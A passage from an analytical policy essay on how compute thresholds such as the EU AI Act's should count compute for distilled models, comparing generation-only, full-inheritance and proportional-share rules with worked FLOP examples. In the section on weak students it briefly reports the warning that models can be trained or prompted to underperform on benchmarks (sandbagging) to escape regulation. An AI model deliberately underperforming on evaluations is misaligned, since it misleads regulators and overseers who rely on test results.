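G is the number of tokens the teacher writes or scores. If several teachers contributed, each adds its own 2NG. In the worked example, the student's total rises from 4.8 × 10^23 to 4.48 × 10^24 FLOP. This is more than nine times the student-only count but less than half the European threshold for systemic risk.

### What the teacher does for each kind of data

An estimate of 2N operations per generated token is fair only if the teacher stores its intermediate results as it generates text. Otherwise it would have to reprocess all the preceding text for each new token. Processing the prompt also takes about 2N operations per token, although the teacher can reuse that work when it generates several answers to the same prompt. G should therefore include prompt tokens, which account for most of the compute when, for example, the teacher reads a textbook page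 and writes one exam question about it.

Scoring a fixed corpus for soft labels takes 2N operations per token. If the corpus is as long as the student's training run, the scoring takes N / (3n) times as much compute as the student's training, or about 42 times in the worked example. Scoring all 10 trillion tokens would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as much as the teacher used to write its synthetic text, including the majority that the developer discarded. The generation-only rule treats stored and live labels alike, so it avoids the classification problem in the European study. If the teacher wrote the text, it computed the probabilities while writing, so a developer who saved them needs no further scoring pass.

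In on-policy distillation, the student writes each token (2n operations), the teacher scores it (2N) and the student trains on it (6n). Suppose the student in the worked example finished its training with 10 billion tokens of on-policy distillation. The teacher's scoring would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the student's writing 1.6 × 10^20 and the student's training 4.8 × 10^20. The stage would add about 4% to the student's count, nearly all of it from the teacher.

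### Discarded samples

A developer who generates data usually keeps only part of it. Erben and colleagues give the examples of generating 10 responses and keeping the best, or generating 100 and keeping the top 1%. If the developer keeps a fraction a of the tokens, each kept token has taken 2N / a operations to produce. The student then spends 6n operations training on it once. Dividing one by the other gives

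generation compute / training compute = N / (3na)

In the worked example, this ratio is 1 trillion / (3 × 8 billion × 0.2), or about 208. The kept text makes up 4% of the student's 10 trillion training tokens, so generation takes 8.3 times as much compute as training over the whole run. A student that trained on the kept text several times would have a proportionally lower ratio on those tokens.

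Whether the discards count makes a large difference:

| What counts as generation | Generation compute | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
| All 2 trillion tokens | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.48 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Only the 400 billion kept tokens | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP |

Erben and colleagues see the varying rejection rate as a reason not to count generation at all, because the same piece of text could have taken very different amounts of compute to obtain. But a regulator needs only the total for the project, not the compute for each piece of text. Whether to count discarded text should depend on whether it helped the student. If a developer picks the best of ten answers, the nine rejected answers helped, because the chosen answer is better than a typical one only as a result of the comparison. A batch that the developer deleted because of a software bug contributed nothing, so there is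 a good case for leaving it out.

Counting discards also makes the total sensitive to the share of generated tokens the developer keeps. If the developer in the worked example had kept one token in twelve instead of one in five, and still ended up with 400 billion, the student's total would have reached just over 10^25 FLOP. Retention rates do vary this much. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that the company discarded more than half of its fine-tuning data for the mid-sized Llama 4 Maverick and 95% for the much larger Behemoth, but does not state how much of that data a model had written. For generated data, keeping 5% would multiply the compute behind each kept token by 20.

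### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero shows what a compute count misses if it leaves out data generation. The program played against itself and chose each move by searching through many possible continuations, using its neural network to evaluate the positions. The search improved on the network's own move suggestions, and the improved suggestions became the network's training data. In effect, the network combined with the search was a teacher for the network alone.

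Erben and colleagues estimate that generating a move takes about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it takes about 1 × 10^11, a ratio of 540. Training takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, so by these figures each move takes about 1,600 forward passes to generate. Counting only the training compute, 6nd, would omit 99.8% of the total.

The case also supports counting the compute spent on discarded outputs. Teacher and student are the same size, so the ratio formula gives 540 when a is about 1/1,600, as if the program had written 1,600 moves and kept one. The chosen move was worth learning from because the program had also explored continuations it did not play.

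Self-play also counts under the test Erben and colleagues propose, but the generation-only rule counts it without requiring anyone to judge how useful the games would be to another model.

### Graders and reward models

A grader is a model that reads candidate answers and rates them. It uses about two operations per parameter for every token it reads, including tokens the developer later rejects. If a grader with 70 billion parameters had read all 2 trillion generated tokens in the worked example, it would have used 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half as much as the student's training. If the trillion-parameter teacher had graded its own text in a separate pass, the student's total would have risen to 8.48 × 10^24 FLOP. Grading is scoring, so it belongs in G. It would be odd for a rule to count the samples a grader rejected but leave out the compute used to grade them.

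Reward models, which developers train to grade responses in reinforcement learning, raise a further problem. Epoch AI notes in its joint essay that reinforcement learning may involve generating millions of responses. The essay also reports that OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier". If reward models are treated like teachers, the generation-only rule counts the compute used to run them but not the compute used to train them.

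The analogy is weak when a developer trains a reward model for only one student. Erben and colleagues make an exception for generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, and count the training of both. A reward model that a developer keeps retraining on the student's latest answers is similar. I would count its training too, since it has no other use.

The boundary of data generation is less clear. Epoch AI points to Kimi K2, whose developer used models to generate whole training environments, with tool specifications, tasks and grading rubrics. Developers also use models to filter and augment data that people wrote. A size limit could settle most small cases. A classifier with 100 million parameters that read 100 trillion tokens of web text would use 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 4% of the student's training compute in the worked example.

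### What generation costs in practice

Companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*), so there are few figures for data generation. In its joint essay, Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher, took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. This is an outside estimate, and Epoch AI describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case because so much of its training data was synthetic.

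For some other students, the rules of thumb give a rough figure from published model and dataset sizes:

| Student | Writing or scoring | Student's training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | not given | not given | about 0.25 |
| 32-billion student of DeepSeek-R1 | 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | up to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | up to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.6 |
| 1.5-billion student of DeepSeek-R1 | 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 8.2 |
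| Worked example | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 8.3 |

The figures for R1's students include only the text that DeepSeek kept and one pass of fine-tuning on it. They exclude the pretraining of the students' base models, which would make the ratios far smaller. The ratio in the worked example is therefore relatively high, mainly because its teacher is 125 times the size of its student. For a student like phi-4, the rule would raise the compute count by about a quarter, which is small compared with the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds.

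Records of chip use are a poor substitute for token counts. To convert FLOP to GPU-hours, Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15 to 35% of peak speed for pretraining but only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, because it involves a lot of inference, which uses chips less fully. Their appendix gives an even lower range of 1 to 10%. If generation runs at 5 to 20% on their reference chip, the Nvidia H800, the 4 × 10^24 FLOP in the worked example would take between 6 and 22 million GPU-hours. A regulator who had only the GPU-hours and assumed 25% utilization could overestimate the compute by up to a factor of five.

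Financial accounts are even less informative. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. The remainder combines synthetic data generation with experiments and unreleased models.

### Data bought through an interface

A developer who buys text through another company's interface can count the tokens but usually doesn't know how large the teacher is. The developer can't use the hardware-based method either, because the teacher runs on someone else's chips. The developer also can't see whether the seller generated several answers and returned only one.

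Suppose the developer in the worked example had bought the 400 billion tokens and knew only that the teacher had between 200 billion and 2 trillion active parameters. Generating the tokens would then have taken between 1.6 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the student's total to between 6.4 × 10^23 and 2.1 × 10^24. That range is too wide for the European guidelines, which require estimates to be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines*. But the whole range lies between the European thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, so the uncertainty doesn't change the student's legal classification.

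Small purchases matter even less. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Neither the length of the exchanges nor the size of the models is public, but even at 2,000 tokens per exchange and a trillion active parameters, generation would have taken about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% of the European threshold for systemic risk. A regulator could let buyers use a deliberately high default for the teacher's size and ask for better evidence only when the estimate came close to a threshold.

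### Llama 4 and forward passes with two uses

Llama 4 Maverick learned from soft labels, some of which its teacher, Behemoth, produced during Behemoth's own training. In its post of April 5, 2025, Meta states that codistillation "amortizes the computational cost" of the teacher's forward passes for most of the student's training data. Meta ran Behemoth separately on new data it added for the student.

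Behemoth spent 6N operations on each training token, and 2N of those went into computing its own probabilities. The same probabilities could serve as Maverick's targets, so the labels for this part of the data took almost no additional compute.

Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and Maverick has 17 billion. Meta reports more than 30 trillion tokens for its overall data mixture but gives no separate figure for Maverick. If Maverick trained on 30 trillion tokens, its own training took about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the corresponding forward passes through Behemoth took about 1.7 × 10^25. Counting all of those passes toward Maverick brings its total to about twice the European threshold. Counting only the passes run separately for new data gives a much lower total, possibly well below the threshold, depending on how much new data there was.

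The smaller figure fits the logic of the generation-only rule better, because Meta would have run the shared passes anyway. It also keeps the same operations out of two models' totals. But it predicts capability poorly. Two students could learn from identical labels and receive very different counts because one developer trained teacher and student together and the other did not. There is also a risk that the shared passes never appear in the count of any released model. Behemoth was still training when Meta published its post, and a researcher's notes titled *Llama 4* state that Meta abandoned it before release because it performed poorly. (Splitting the passes between the two models would require a rule for dividing shared compute, as does sharing one dataset among many students.)

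### Why stop at generation?

The European Commission has adopted a version of this rule. The main argument for it is that developers usually generate data for a particular project. A company trains a large teacher for many reasons, such as selling access to it, and would often have trained it without any student. But it generates 2 trillion tokens of training data because it wants to train a model on them. When the data serves one student, adding this compute to the student's total counts compute that the developer chose to use for that student.

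The spending is also recent and easy to record. Generation is often part of the same project as the student, whereas the teacher's pretraining may have happened years earlier at another company. At Denain and Wu's assumed prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the generation in the worked example would cost roughly $8 million to $67 million. A company that spends this much has invoices or cluster logs, and the software that runs the teacher can count the tokens it generates.

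Erben and colleagues would not count the inference compute spent on generating data, because other models can reuse the data. Reuse is a good reason not to attribute the full amount to every later student, but a weaker reason to attribute none of it to any student, particularly the first, whose developer commissioned the data.

### Can developers trace the data?

Microsoft has challenged the claim that generation is easy to count. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asks to remove the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. An entry in Germany's Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry on June 23, 2025. Microsoft developed phi-4, so it has experience generating synthetic training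 data and an interest in how the compute is counted.

Microsoft argues that the compute used to generate data has no direct connection to the data in the final training mixture. An entire synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the mixture, and Microsoft calls it "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute used to generate the portions that do.

This seems too strong for data that a company generates itself. If the company knows how many tokens it generated and how many went into the mixture, it can assign compute to the used tokens proportionally, which gives the 8 × 10^23 FLOP for the kept text in the worked example. If it knows only how many tokens it generated, it can report the full 4 × 10^24 FLOP as an upper bound. Neither calculation requires tracing a sentence back to the operations that produced it. Microsoft itself recommends compute as a "readily trackable metric" in the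 same paper, partly because developers will have to track it anyway to work out their energy use.

The objection is much stronger for data with no generation records. A company may have built up its datasets over years, mixing human text with text that models wrote or edited. Web pages also contain model output that nobody generated for training. A workable rule would have to cover only data that the developer generated, commissioned or knowingly bought as synthetic. That would leave some of the teacher's contribution uncounted and, unless the law required records, give developers a reason not to keep them.

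### Teachers of unequal quality

Even with perfect records, the rule would have another weakness, because generation compute is a poor measure of data quality. If two teachers each have 100 billion active parameters, but one was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 20 trillion, the second took ten times as much compute to train and should be considerably stronger. Both use 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token, so the rule attributes the same generation compute to their students for the same amount of text.

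The formula reflects the teacher's size, which usually correlates with capability. That link is weaker for mixture-of-experts models because the formula counts only active parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion on every token. A student of the Llama model would therefore be assigned about eleven times as much compute per generated token, even though R1 is much better at mathematics.

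Counting the compute spent on discarded outputs can make the ranking worse. Suppose a developer asks a teacher to solve hard mathematics problems and keeps only the correct solutions. If a strong teacher gets half of them right and a weak teacher of the same size gets 5% right, with solutions of similar length, the weak teacher needs ten times as much compute for each solution kept. The weak teacher's student is therefore assigned more compute, although there is no reason to expect it to be more capable.

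In the Mistral comparison, adding the teacher's scoring raises the 14-billion-parameter student's total to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which narrows the gap with Qwen 3 14B from at least twelvefold to a little over sevenfold. Some of the remaining gap may be due to differences in data and training methods, but the rule also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

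## Adding the teacher's training in full

Under full inheritance, a student's total includes its own training, the generation compute and all the compute used to train its teacher. The formula for the generation-only rule gains one term:

full inheritance ≈ 6nd + 2NG + 6ND

In the worked example, the three terms are 4.8 × 10^23, 4 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^26, so the student's total is about 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP. This is more than 12 times the European threshold for systemic risk and just above the American thresholds. The teacher's training makes up 96% of the total and the student's own training 0.4%.

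The student's own size therefore hardly affects the total. A student with 70 billion parameters would take almost nine times as much compute to train on the same 10 trillion tokens, but its total would be only 3% higher. When a student is much smaller than its teacher, whether its total exceeds the threshold depends almost entirely on whether the teacher's training compute did.

### The gap in the law

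Unlike the generation-only rule, full inheritance gives a student a higher total if its teacher trained on more data. It also makes thresholds harder to avoid through distillation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats distillation as one kind of model reuse and discusses two others, both from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained agent demonstrates a task to a new one, which may surpass it. In reincarnation, developers use earlier agents to train a new one faster.

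The savings they cite vary widely. Some distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. A kickstarted agent needed almost ten times fewer training steps, and reincarnated agents matched their predecessors with 10 to 15 times less compute. For distilled models, they use a working figure of up to tenfold, based partly on the fact that students can be about ten times smaller than their teachers. That inference is loose because a model with a tenth of the parameters takes a tenth of the compute per token, but its developer may train it on more tokens.

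The paper describes two ways a developer could exploit the gap. The developer could use a teacher below the threshold to train a student about as capable as a model above the threshold. Or it could train an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the students. The paper adds that the second route depends on whether the authorities check for unreleased models.

They propose two remedies. One is to regulate a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. (The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 took a similar approach.) The other is to lower the threshold tenfold for students, to 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 10^25 in the United States.

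These remedies cover different models. In the worked example, the first remedy covers the student because the teacher is above both thresholds. Lowering the thresholds doesn't, because the student's own training took only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still below them. Now suppose a teacher was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and its student with 2 × 10^24, with little generation compute. The lowered European threshold covers this student. The first remedy doesn't, and neither does full inheritance, because the total is only about 7 × 10^24. Full inheritance therefore works well for the incognito teacher but poorly when the teacher stays below the threshold.

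Pistillo and Villalobos expected the burden on regulators to be small, since fewer than 40 organizations had developed models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. But a firm that isn't among them can still distil a model from one of theirs. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow, and point out that a team of six developed Orca, a student of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

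### Counting a whole project

A regulator could also count compute by project instead of by model. The developer would count all the compute it used to produce the student, including compute used to train any teacher of its own, but leave out the compute behind resources that anyone can obtain for free. A small firm that trained a student on text from an open model would not have to count the compute that a much richer company used to train that model.

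A large company could exploit the exemption by releasing its teacher openly and then not counting the teacher's training compute toward its own student models. One remedy is to count the training compute of teachers the developer itself released in the previous six months or so.

Suppose the company in the worked example releases its teacher in January and trains a student in March. The student's total is 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP. Another firm that runs the same open teacher to train an identical student in March counts 4.48 × 10^24 FLOP, as it would under the generation-only rule. If the first company waits until September to train its student, it can report the lower figure too.

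Two identical models can therefore receive totals that differ by a factor of 28. This makes the total a poor predictor of capability, but a reasonable measure if the purpose is to identify well-resourced developers. Defining a project is the harder problem. A company that trained its teacher mainly to sell access could say the teacher belonged to a different project with its own budget and revenue. To prevent this, the rule would have to count any teacher that the company trained and either kept unreleased or sold access to, regardless of why the company trained it.

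### Teachers of teachers

Many teachers learned from earlier teachers. If the rule counted only a student's direct teacher, a developer could lower the total by adding an intermediate model. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter student in the worked example writes 2 trillion tokens for a second student of the same size, which also trains on 10 trillion tokens. Writing those tokens takes 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding the training of both students brings the second student's total to just under 10^24 FLOP, which no longer includes the trillion-parameter teacher. Counting every generation brings the total back up to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP.

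Earlier teachers add fairly little to the total while training compute keeps growing. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If each teacher used four times as much compute as its own teacher, all the earlier ones together would add 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or one third of the latest teacher's compute. But if successive teachers all used the same amount, a student at the end of a line of ten teachers would inherit ten times its direct teacher's own training compute, with no reason to expect it to be correspondingly more capable.

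A second problem is that an older model may be counted twice if it contributes to the student by more than one route. Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP taught the teacher in the worked example and also wrote some of the student's data. If the developer counts its training compute twice, once for each route, the student's total is about 1.84 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer counts it only once, the total is about 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP.

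Counting it once makes more sense, because the second route required no second training run. Erben and colleagues recommend the same for merged models that share a base: count the base once, then add the compute used to specialize each version. Applied to distillation, the rule becomes

full inheritance = student's training + generation + the sum of all distinct training runs among its ancestors

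with the generation compute of earlier generations included in the same way.

DeepSeek's models show why the rule should refer to training runs and not to named models. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, its general-purpose model, and reportedly used text from V3 in R1's fine-tuning. V3's own fine-tuning had reportedly drawn on reasoning examples from an earlier model in the R1 series. By name, each is the other's teacher. If x is the compute used for V3 alone and y the compute used for R1 alone, then

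V3's total = x + R1's total

R1's total = y + V3's total

Substituting the second line into the first gives V3's total = x + y + V3's total, which has no finite solution.

The circle disappears when the runs are listed in chronological order: V3's pretraining, the earlier R1-series model, V3's fine-tuning, and finally R1. Rough numbers show how much the counting method matters. Epoch AI estimates R1's compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Erben and colleagues put about 20% of it in post-training. That leaves 3.2 × 10^24 for V3's pretraining and 8 × 10^23 for R1's later training. We assume that the earlier R1-series model also started from V3's base and took another 8 × 10^23, and we ignore the small amounts for V3's fine-tuning and for generation.

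| Model | Each run counted once | Each route counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| R1 | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP |

Counting by route puts R1 above the European threshold, but only because V3's pretraining enters its total three times.

The same question arises for dollar costs. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million for V3 covers the official training of that model and leaves out earlier research. It also leaves out the cost of the teacher from the R1 series, so it isn't the full cost of V3's capabilities.

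### A thousand examples

Under full inheritance, a student's total depends very little on how much it learned from its teacher. Suppose the student in the worked example had trained on 1,000 examples from the teacher, each 5,000 tokens long, and otherwise on human-written text. Its total would be 1.20 × 10^26 FLOP. If the teacher had written all 10 trillion training tokens, with none discarded, the total would be 1.40 × 10^26 FLOP. The student would have received two million times as much text from the teacher in the second case, but its total would be only 17% higher.

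A minimum-use cutoff could exempt students that barely used the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a similar cutoff for fine-tuning, which would count only if it took more than 15% of the compute of the original training. They based this figure on the smallest increase in compute that produces a detectable improvement. In data from Chinchilla, a study of how performance grows with compute, a model's error has to fall by about 2% to be distinguishable from random variation. Error is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15, so compute must grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144. That is a 14.4% increase, which they round up to 15%.

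To use such a cutoff for distillation, a regulator would have to decide what to measure. Two simple options are the teacher's share of the student's training tokens and the generation compute as a percentage of the student's training compute:

| Student | Share of training tokens | Generation / student's training |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4% | 830% |
| Same student with 1,000 examples | 0.00005% | 0.002% |
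| 32-billion student of DeepSeek-R1 | 0.02% | 0.01% |

(The last row includes the student's pretraining as a Qwen2.5 model, on about 18 trillion tokens.)

With a 15% cutoff, the teacher's training compute would be added to the student's total in the worked example under the second measure but not the first. R1's student would have nothing added under either measure, although R1's examples brought it within three points of R1 on MATH. If a regulator counted only fine-tuning data, all of which came from R1 in this case, R1's training would be added in full, but the same would happen to a student fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples from its teacher. The volume of data is a poor guide to how much a student learned, so any cutoff based on it will misclassify some students.

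Some minimum is still necessary because web pages contain chatbot-written text. Without one, almost any new model trained on recent web data would have the training compute of the largest chatbots added to its total. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) exclude publicly accessible synthetic data from generation compute because it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". It would be even harder to identify the teacher that produced such text and find out how much compute its training took.

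### Weak students

Under full inheritance, a student's total is always higher than its teacher's because it includes the teacher's total and more. The smallest student of DeepSeek-R1 did far worse than R1 on AIME, but the rule would rank it above R1.

One reply is to let developers rebut the presumption that the threshold creates. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, proposed this approach for deciding which models are general-purpose in a 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. A model above the proposed threshold would count as general-purpose unless evidence showed otherwise, for example that it could only transcribe speech.

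The developer of a weak student would also have a good argument against the systemic-risk presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that "match or exceed those of the most advanced models". The developer could show that its student falls well short of the teacher across a broad set of tests.

The evidence would be open to dispute, however. The AI Office called benchmarks "still too immature" to provide reliable criteria for deciding which models are general-purpose. Erben and colleagues warn that developers can train or prompt a model to underperform on benchmarks (sandbagging), and a developer trying to escape regulation would have a reason to do so. Small firms with weak student models would also have to pay for testing, although a threshold is supposed to spare them.

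A minimum for the student's own training compute would exclude the most extreme cases without any testing. European Commission guidance already does something similar. When developers check whether a model is general-purpose, the guidance asks them to count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A tiny student therefore can't be classified as general-purpose just because its teacher was huge.

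### Twenty students of one teacher

If each student's total includes the teacher's training compute and the full generation compute, the totals for the 20 students in the worked example add up to 2.49 × 10^27 FLOP. That is almost 19 times the 1.34 × 10^26 FLOP the developer actually used to train the teacher, generate the data and train all 20 students.

Double counting is a serious error in an account of resources, but a threshold classifies one model at a time and doesn't require anyone to add the totals together. Two students' totals can both include the same teacher's training compute without implying that the teacher was trained twice.

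Ordinary fine-tuning produces the same kind of double counting. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024. Most of each version's abilities come from Llama's pretraining. Counting that pretraining once for every version would vastly overstate the compute Meta used, but including it in the total for any one version would still be correct.

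The reply works only if the totals stay separate. A government that wanted to track national compute use, estimate energy consumption or charge developers a fee per FLOP would need a different count.

Full inheritance would also increase the number of models to evaluate. In the worked example, one teacher brings 20 students above the European threshold. The AI Office's draft would require a developer to assess systemic risk separately for each distinct model. A single family of small students could contain as many models as the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want thresholds to pick out. A regulator could reduce the work by letting closely related students share some evaluations, particularly if the teacher had already undergone them.

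### Merged and initialized weights

The European Commission's guidelines already use something close to full inheritance when a developer reuses a model's weights (its parameters). If a developer merges or averages several models, or starts training from existing weights, the Commission includes the compute used to train those weights. For distillation, the guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

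The AI Office had proposed a similar approach for companies that modify another company's model. If the original was below the threshold for systemic risk, the modifier would add the original's compute to its own, provided that it "knows or can reasonably be expected to know" the original figure. In distillation, this condition would protect a developer who bought text from a teacher of unknown size, but it might also encourage developers not to ask about the teacher's size.

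An ancestor model's training compute does not always count in full, even when a developer reuses its weights. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts, their compute adds up to 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, or 10^25 FLOP, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute under this rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

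Taking the largest figure would also solve the ancestry problem for distillation. A student's count would be the highest compute used for any one model in its ancestry, including the student itself. It wouldn't matter how many times an ancestor appeared or how many generations back it was. In the worked example, the student would count as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as its teacher. This rule would be much like Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy, extended to earlier generations.

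There are two good reasons to treat distillation differently from weight reuse. A model that starts from another model's weights inherits everything the earlier training put there, while a student has access only to what the teacher's outputs reveal. An 8-billion-parameter student probably can't hold everything a trillion-parameter teacher learned. Weights are also easier to trace. A developer who reuses weights must have the file and usually knows which model it came from, whereas a dataset may not record who or what wrote it.

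But weight reuse is also a matter of degree. A developer can copy a few layers from an old model and then train on so much new data that little of the original learning remains. A developer can also prune a model heavily, as Mistral did, and use distillation to restore its abilities. If ancestor compute counts in full for copied weights and not at all for distillation, two students with similar abilities can receive very different totals. Full inheritance removes that difference and the incentive to choose one method over the other just to stay below a threshold.

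The difference in records also matters less when one company trains both models, because the company can report the teacher's compute as easily for distillation as for weight reuse.

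## Charging a student a proportional share of the teacher

Full inheritance takes almost no account of how much a student drew on its teacher. A proportional share does, by adding only a fraction s of the teacher's training to the student's own training and the generation compute:

proportional share ≈ 6nd + 2NG + s · 6ND

This is the generation-only rule when s is 0 and full inheritance when s is 1. The weight t in the cost formula of Busbridge and colleagues works the same way, but they set it to either 0 or 1 in all of their scenarios. In the worked example, each percentage point of s adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student reaches the European threshold when s is about 4.6% and the American thresholds when it is about 80%.

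Nobody appears to have proposed this rule as law. The nearest proposals are Pistillo and Villalobos's two remedies, which pass on the teacher's regulated status or lower the threshold tenfold. Neither counts a fraction of the teacher's compute. Erben and colleagues consider attributing compute by contribution, but only to explain why they think it can't be done. The formula and the ways of setting s are therefore a reconstruction, based partly on research into data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour depends on particular pieces of its training data.

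*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls for accounting standards that are hard to game, don't discourage safety work and give consistent results across companies. The main problems with charging a student a proportional share of the teacher's compute are gaming and inconsistency.

### Share of the training tokens

The simplest measure of s is the share of the student's training tokens that the teacher wrote. In the worked example, the teacher wrote 0.4 trillion of 10 trillion tokens, or 4%. That adds 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to about 9.3 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. A developer who already tracks generation compute needs no further records and can calculate s before training starts.

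The proportional rule is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the developer trains the same student on 20 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, and all the additional text is human-written. The student's own training compute doubles, but s falls to 2%, which lowers the total to 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student is probably better because it has had more training, but it is now further below the threshold.

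A small share of tokens can also have a large effect, as with the 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. That student's token share was 0.02%, so the proportional rule would add less than 10^21 FLOP for R1's training.

With soft labels, it isn't clear what to count. The teacher writes none of the text but supplies every target, so s is 0% if the regulator counts text and 100% if it counts targets. Rephrased web pages raise a similar question, because the teacher chose the words but most of the facts came from the page.

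### Share of the teacher's lifetime output

A regulator could instead ask what fraction, s, of all the tokens the teacher ever produces went into the student's project. If the teacher in the worked example writes 2 trillion tokens for the student and 198 trillion for paying customers, s is 1% and the student's total is 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company never releases the teacher and uses it for nothing else, s is 100%, so this measure handles the "incognito" teacher well.

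Faking a high output would take a lot of compute. A company would have to generate more than 41 trillion useless tokens to bring the student of an unreleased teacher below the European threshold. That would take about 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 69% of the compute used to train the teacher.

Nobody knows a teacher's lifetime output until the teacher is retired. On the day the student finishes training, the teacher may have generated little except the student's data, and the student's share, s, then falls as customers use the teacher. To classify the student before release, the developer would have to forecast how much customers will use the teacher. If the teacher's weights are public, anyone can run it, and no one can count all the tokens it generates.

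The measure also has little to do with what the student learned. Two identical students trained on identical text would have different compute totals if one student's teacher had more customers. It is a method for dividing a teacher's compute among its users.

### Performance lost without the teacher's data

Retraining the student without the teacher's data measures more directly what that data contributed. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, defines the influence of a group of training data this way, comparing the full model with one trained without the group. One option for converting the drop in performance into a fraction is to divide it by the full student's score.

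Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, provide figures for a rough calculation. They had models rephrase web pages in various formats, then trained students of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rephrased and half original. They also trained students on web text alone. One web-only student used FineWeb-HQ, the source of the pages, and scored 11.82 on average over 12 benchmarks. Another used DCLM, a stronger web corpus, and scored 13.77. The last two columns below give the points lost by going back to each corpus, as a share of the student's score:

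| Model that rephrased the pages | Format | Student's score | s against FineWeb-HQ | s against DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | extracted knowledge | 11.81 | 0% | −17% |
| Gemma 3 1B | tutorials | 14.30 | 17% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | mathematics problems | 15.31 | 23% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | mathematics problems | 14.76 | 20% | 7% |

The token share is 50% in every row. With the same teacher and web pages, s measured against FineWeb-HQ ranges from zero to 23% depending on the instructions, which the student's developer writes. Because s also depends on which text replaces the teacher's, a developer who wanted a low figure would choose the best corpus available as the replacement.

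The value of s also depends on other choices in the experiment, such as whether the removed data is replaced. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies a small model for tabular data, removes synthetic tasks without generating replacements and keeps the number of training updates the same. If the developer could replace the data with equally good text from another teacher, the loss and s would both be close to zero.

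Overlap causes the same problem inside a single dataset. Suppose two teachers wrote similar solutions to the same problems. Removing either set barely hurts the student's performance, so each teacher gets an s near zero, although removing both would hurt it a lot. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) controls for redundancy by using a benchmark made entirely of invented facts, so that only the documents stating a fact could have taught it. A regulator wouldn't have that advantage, since most of what a teacher writes also appears somewhere on the web.

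Retraining the student without the teacher's data also takes a lot of compute, because results vary between training runs and one comparison isn't enough. To test 50 individual examples on GPT2-small, an old and tiny language model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds and trained one full model and 50 models with one example missing for each seed, or 2,550 runs in total. Removing a teacher's data as a single group takes two runs per seed, but even five pairs would take about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the student in the worked example. This is ten times the student's own training compute and more than the teacher used to generate the data.

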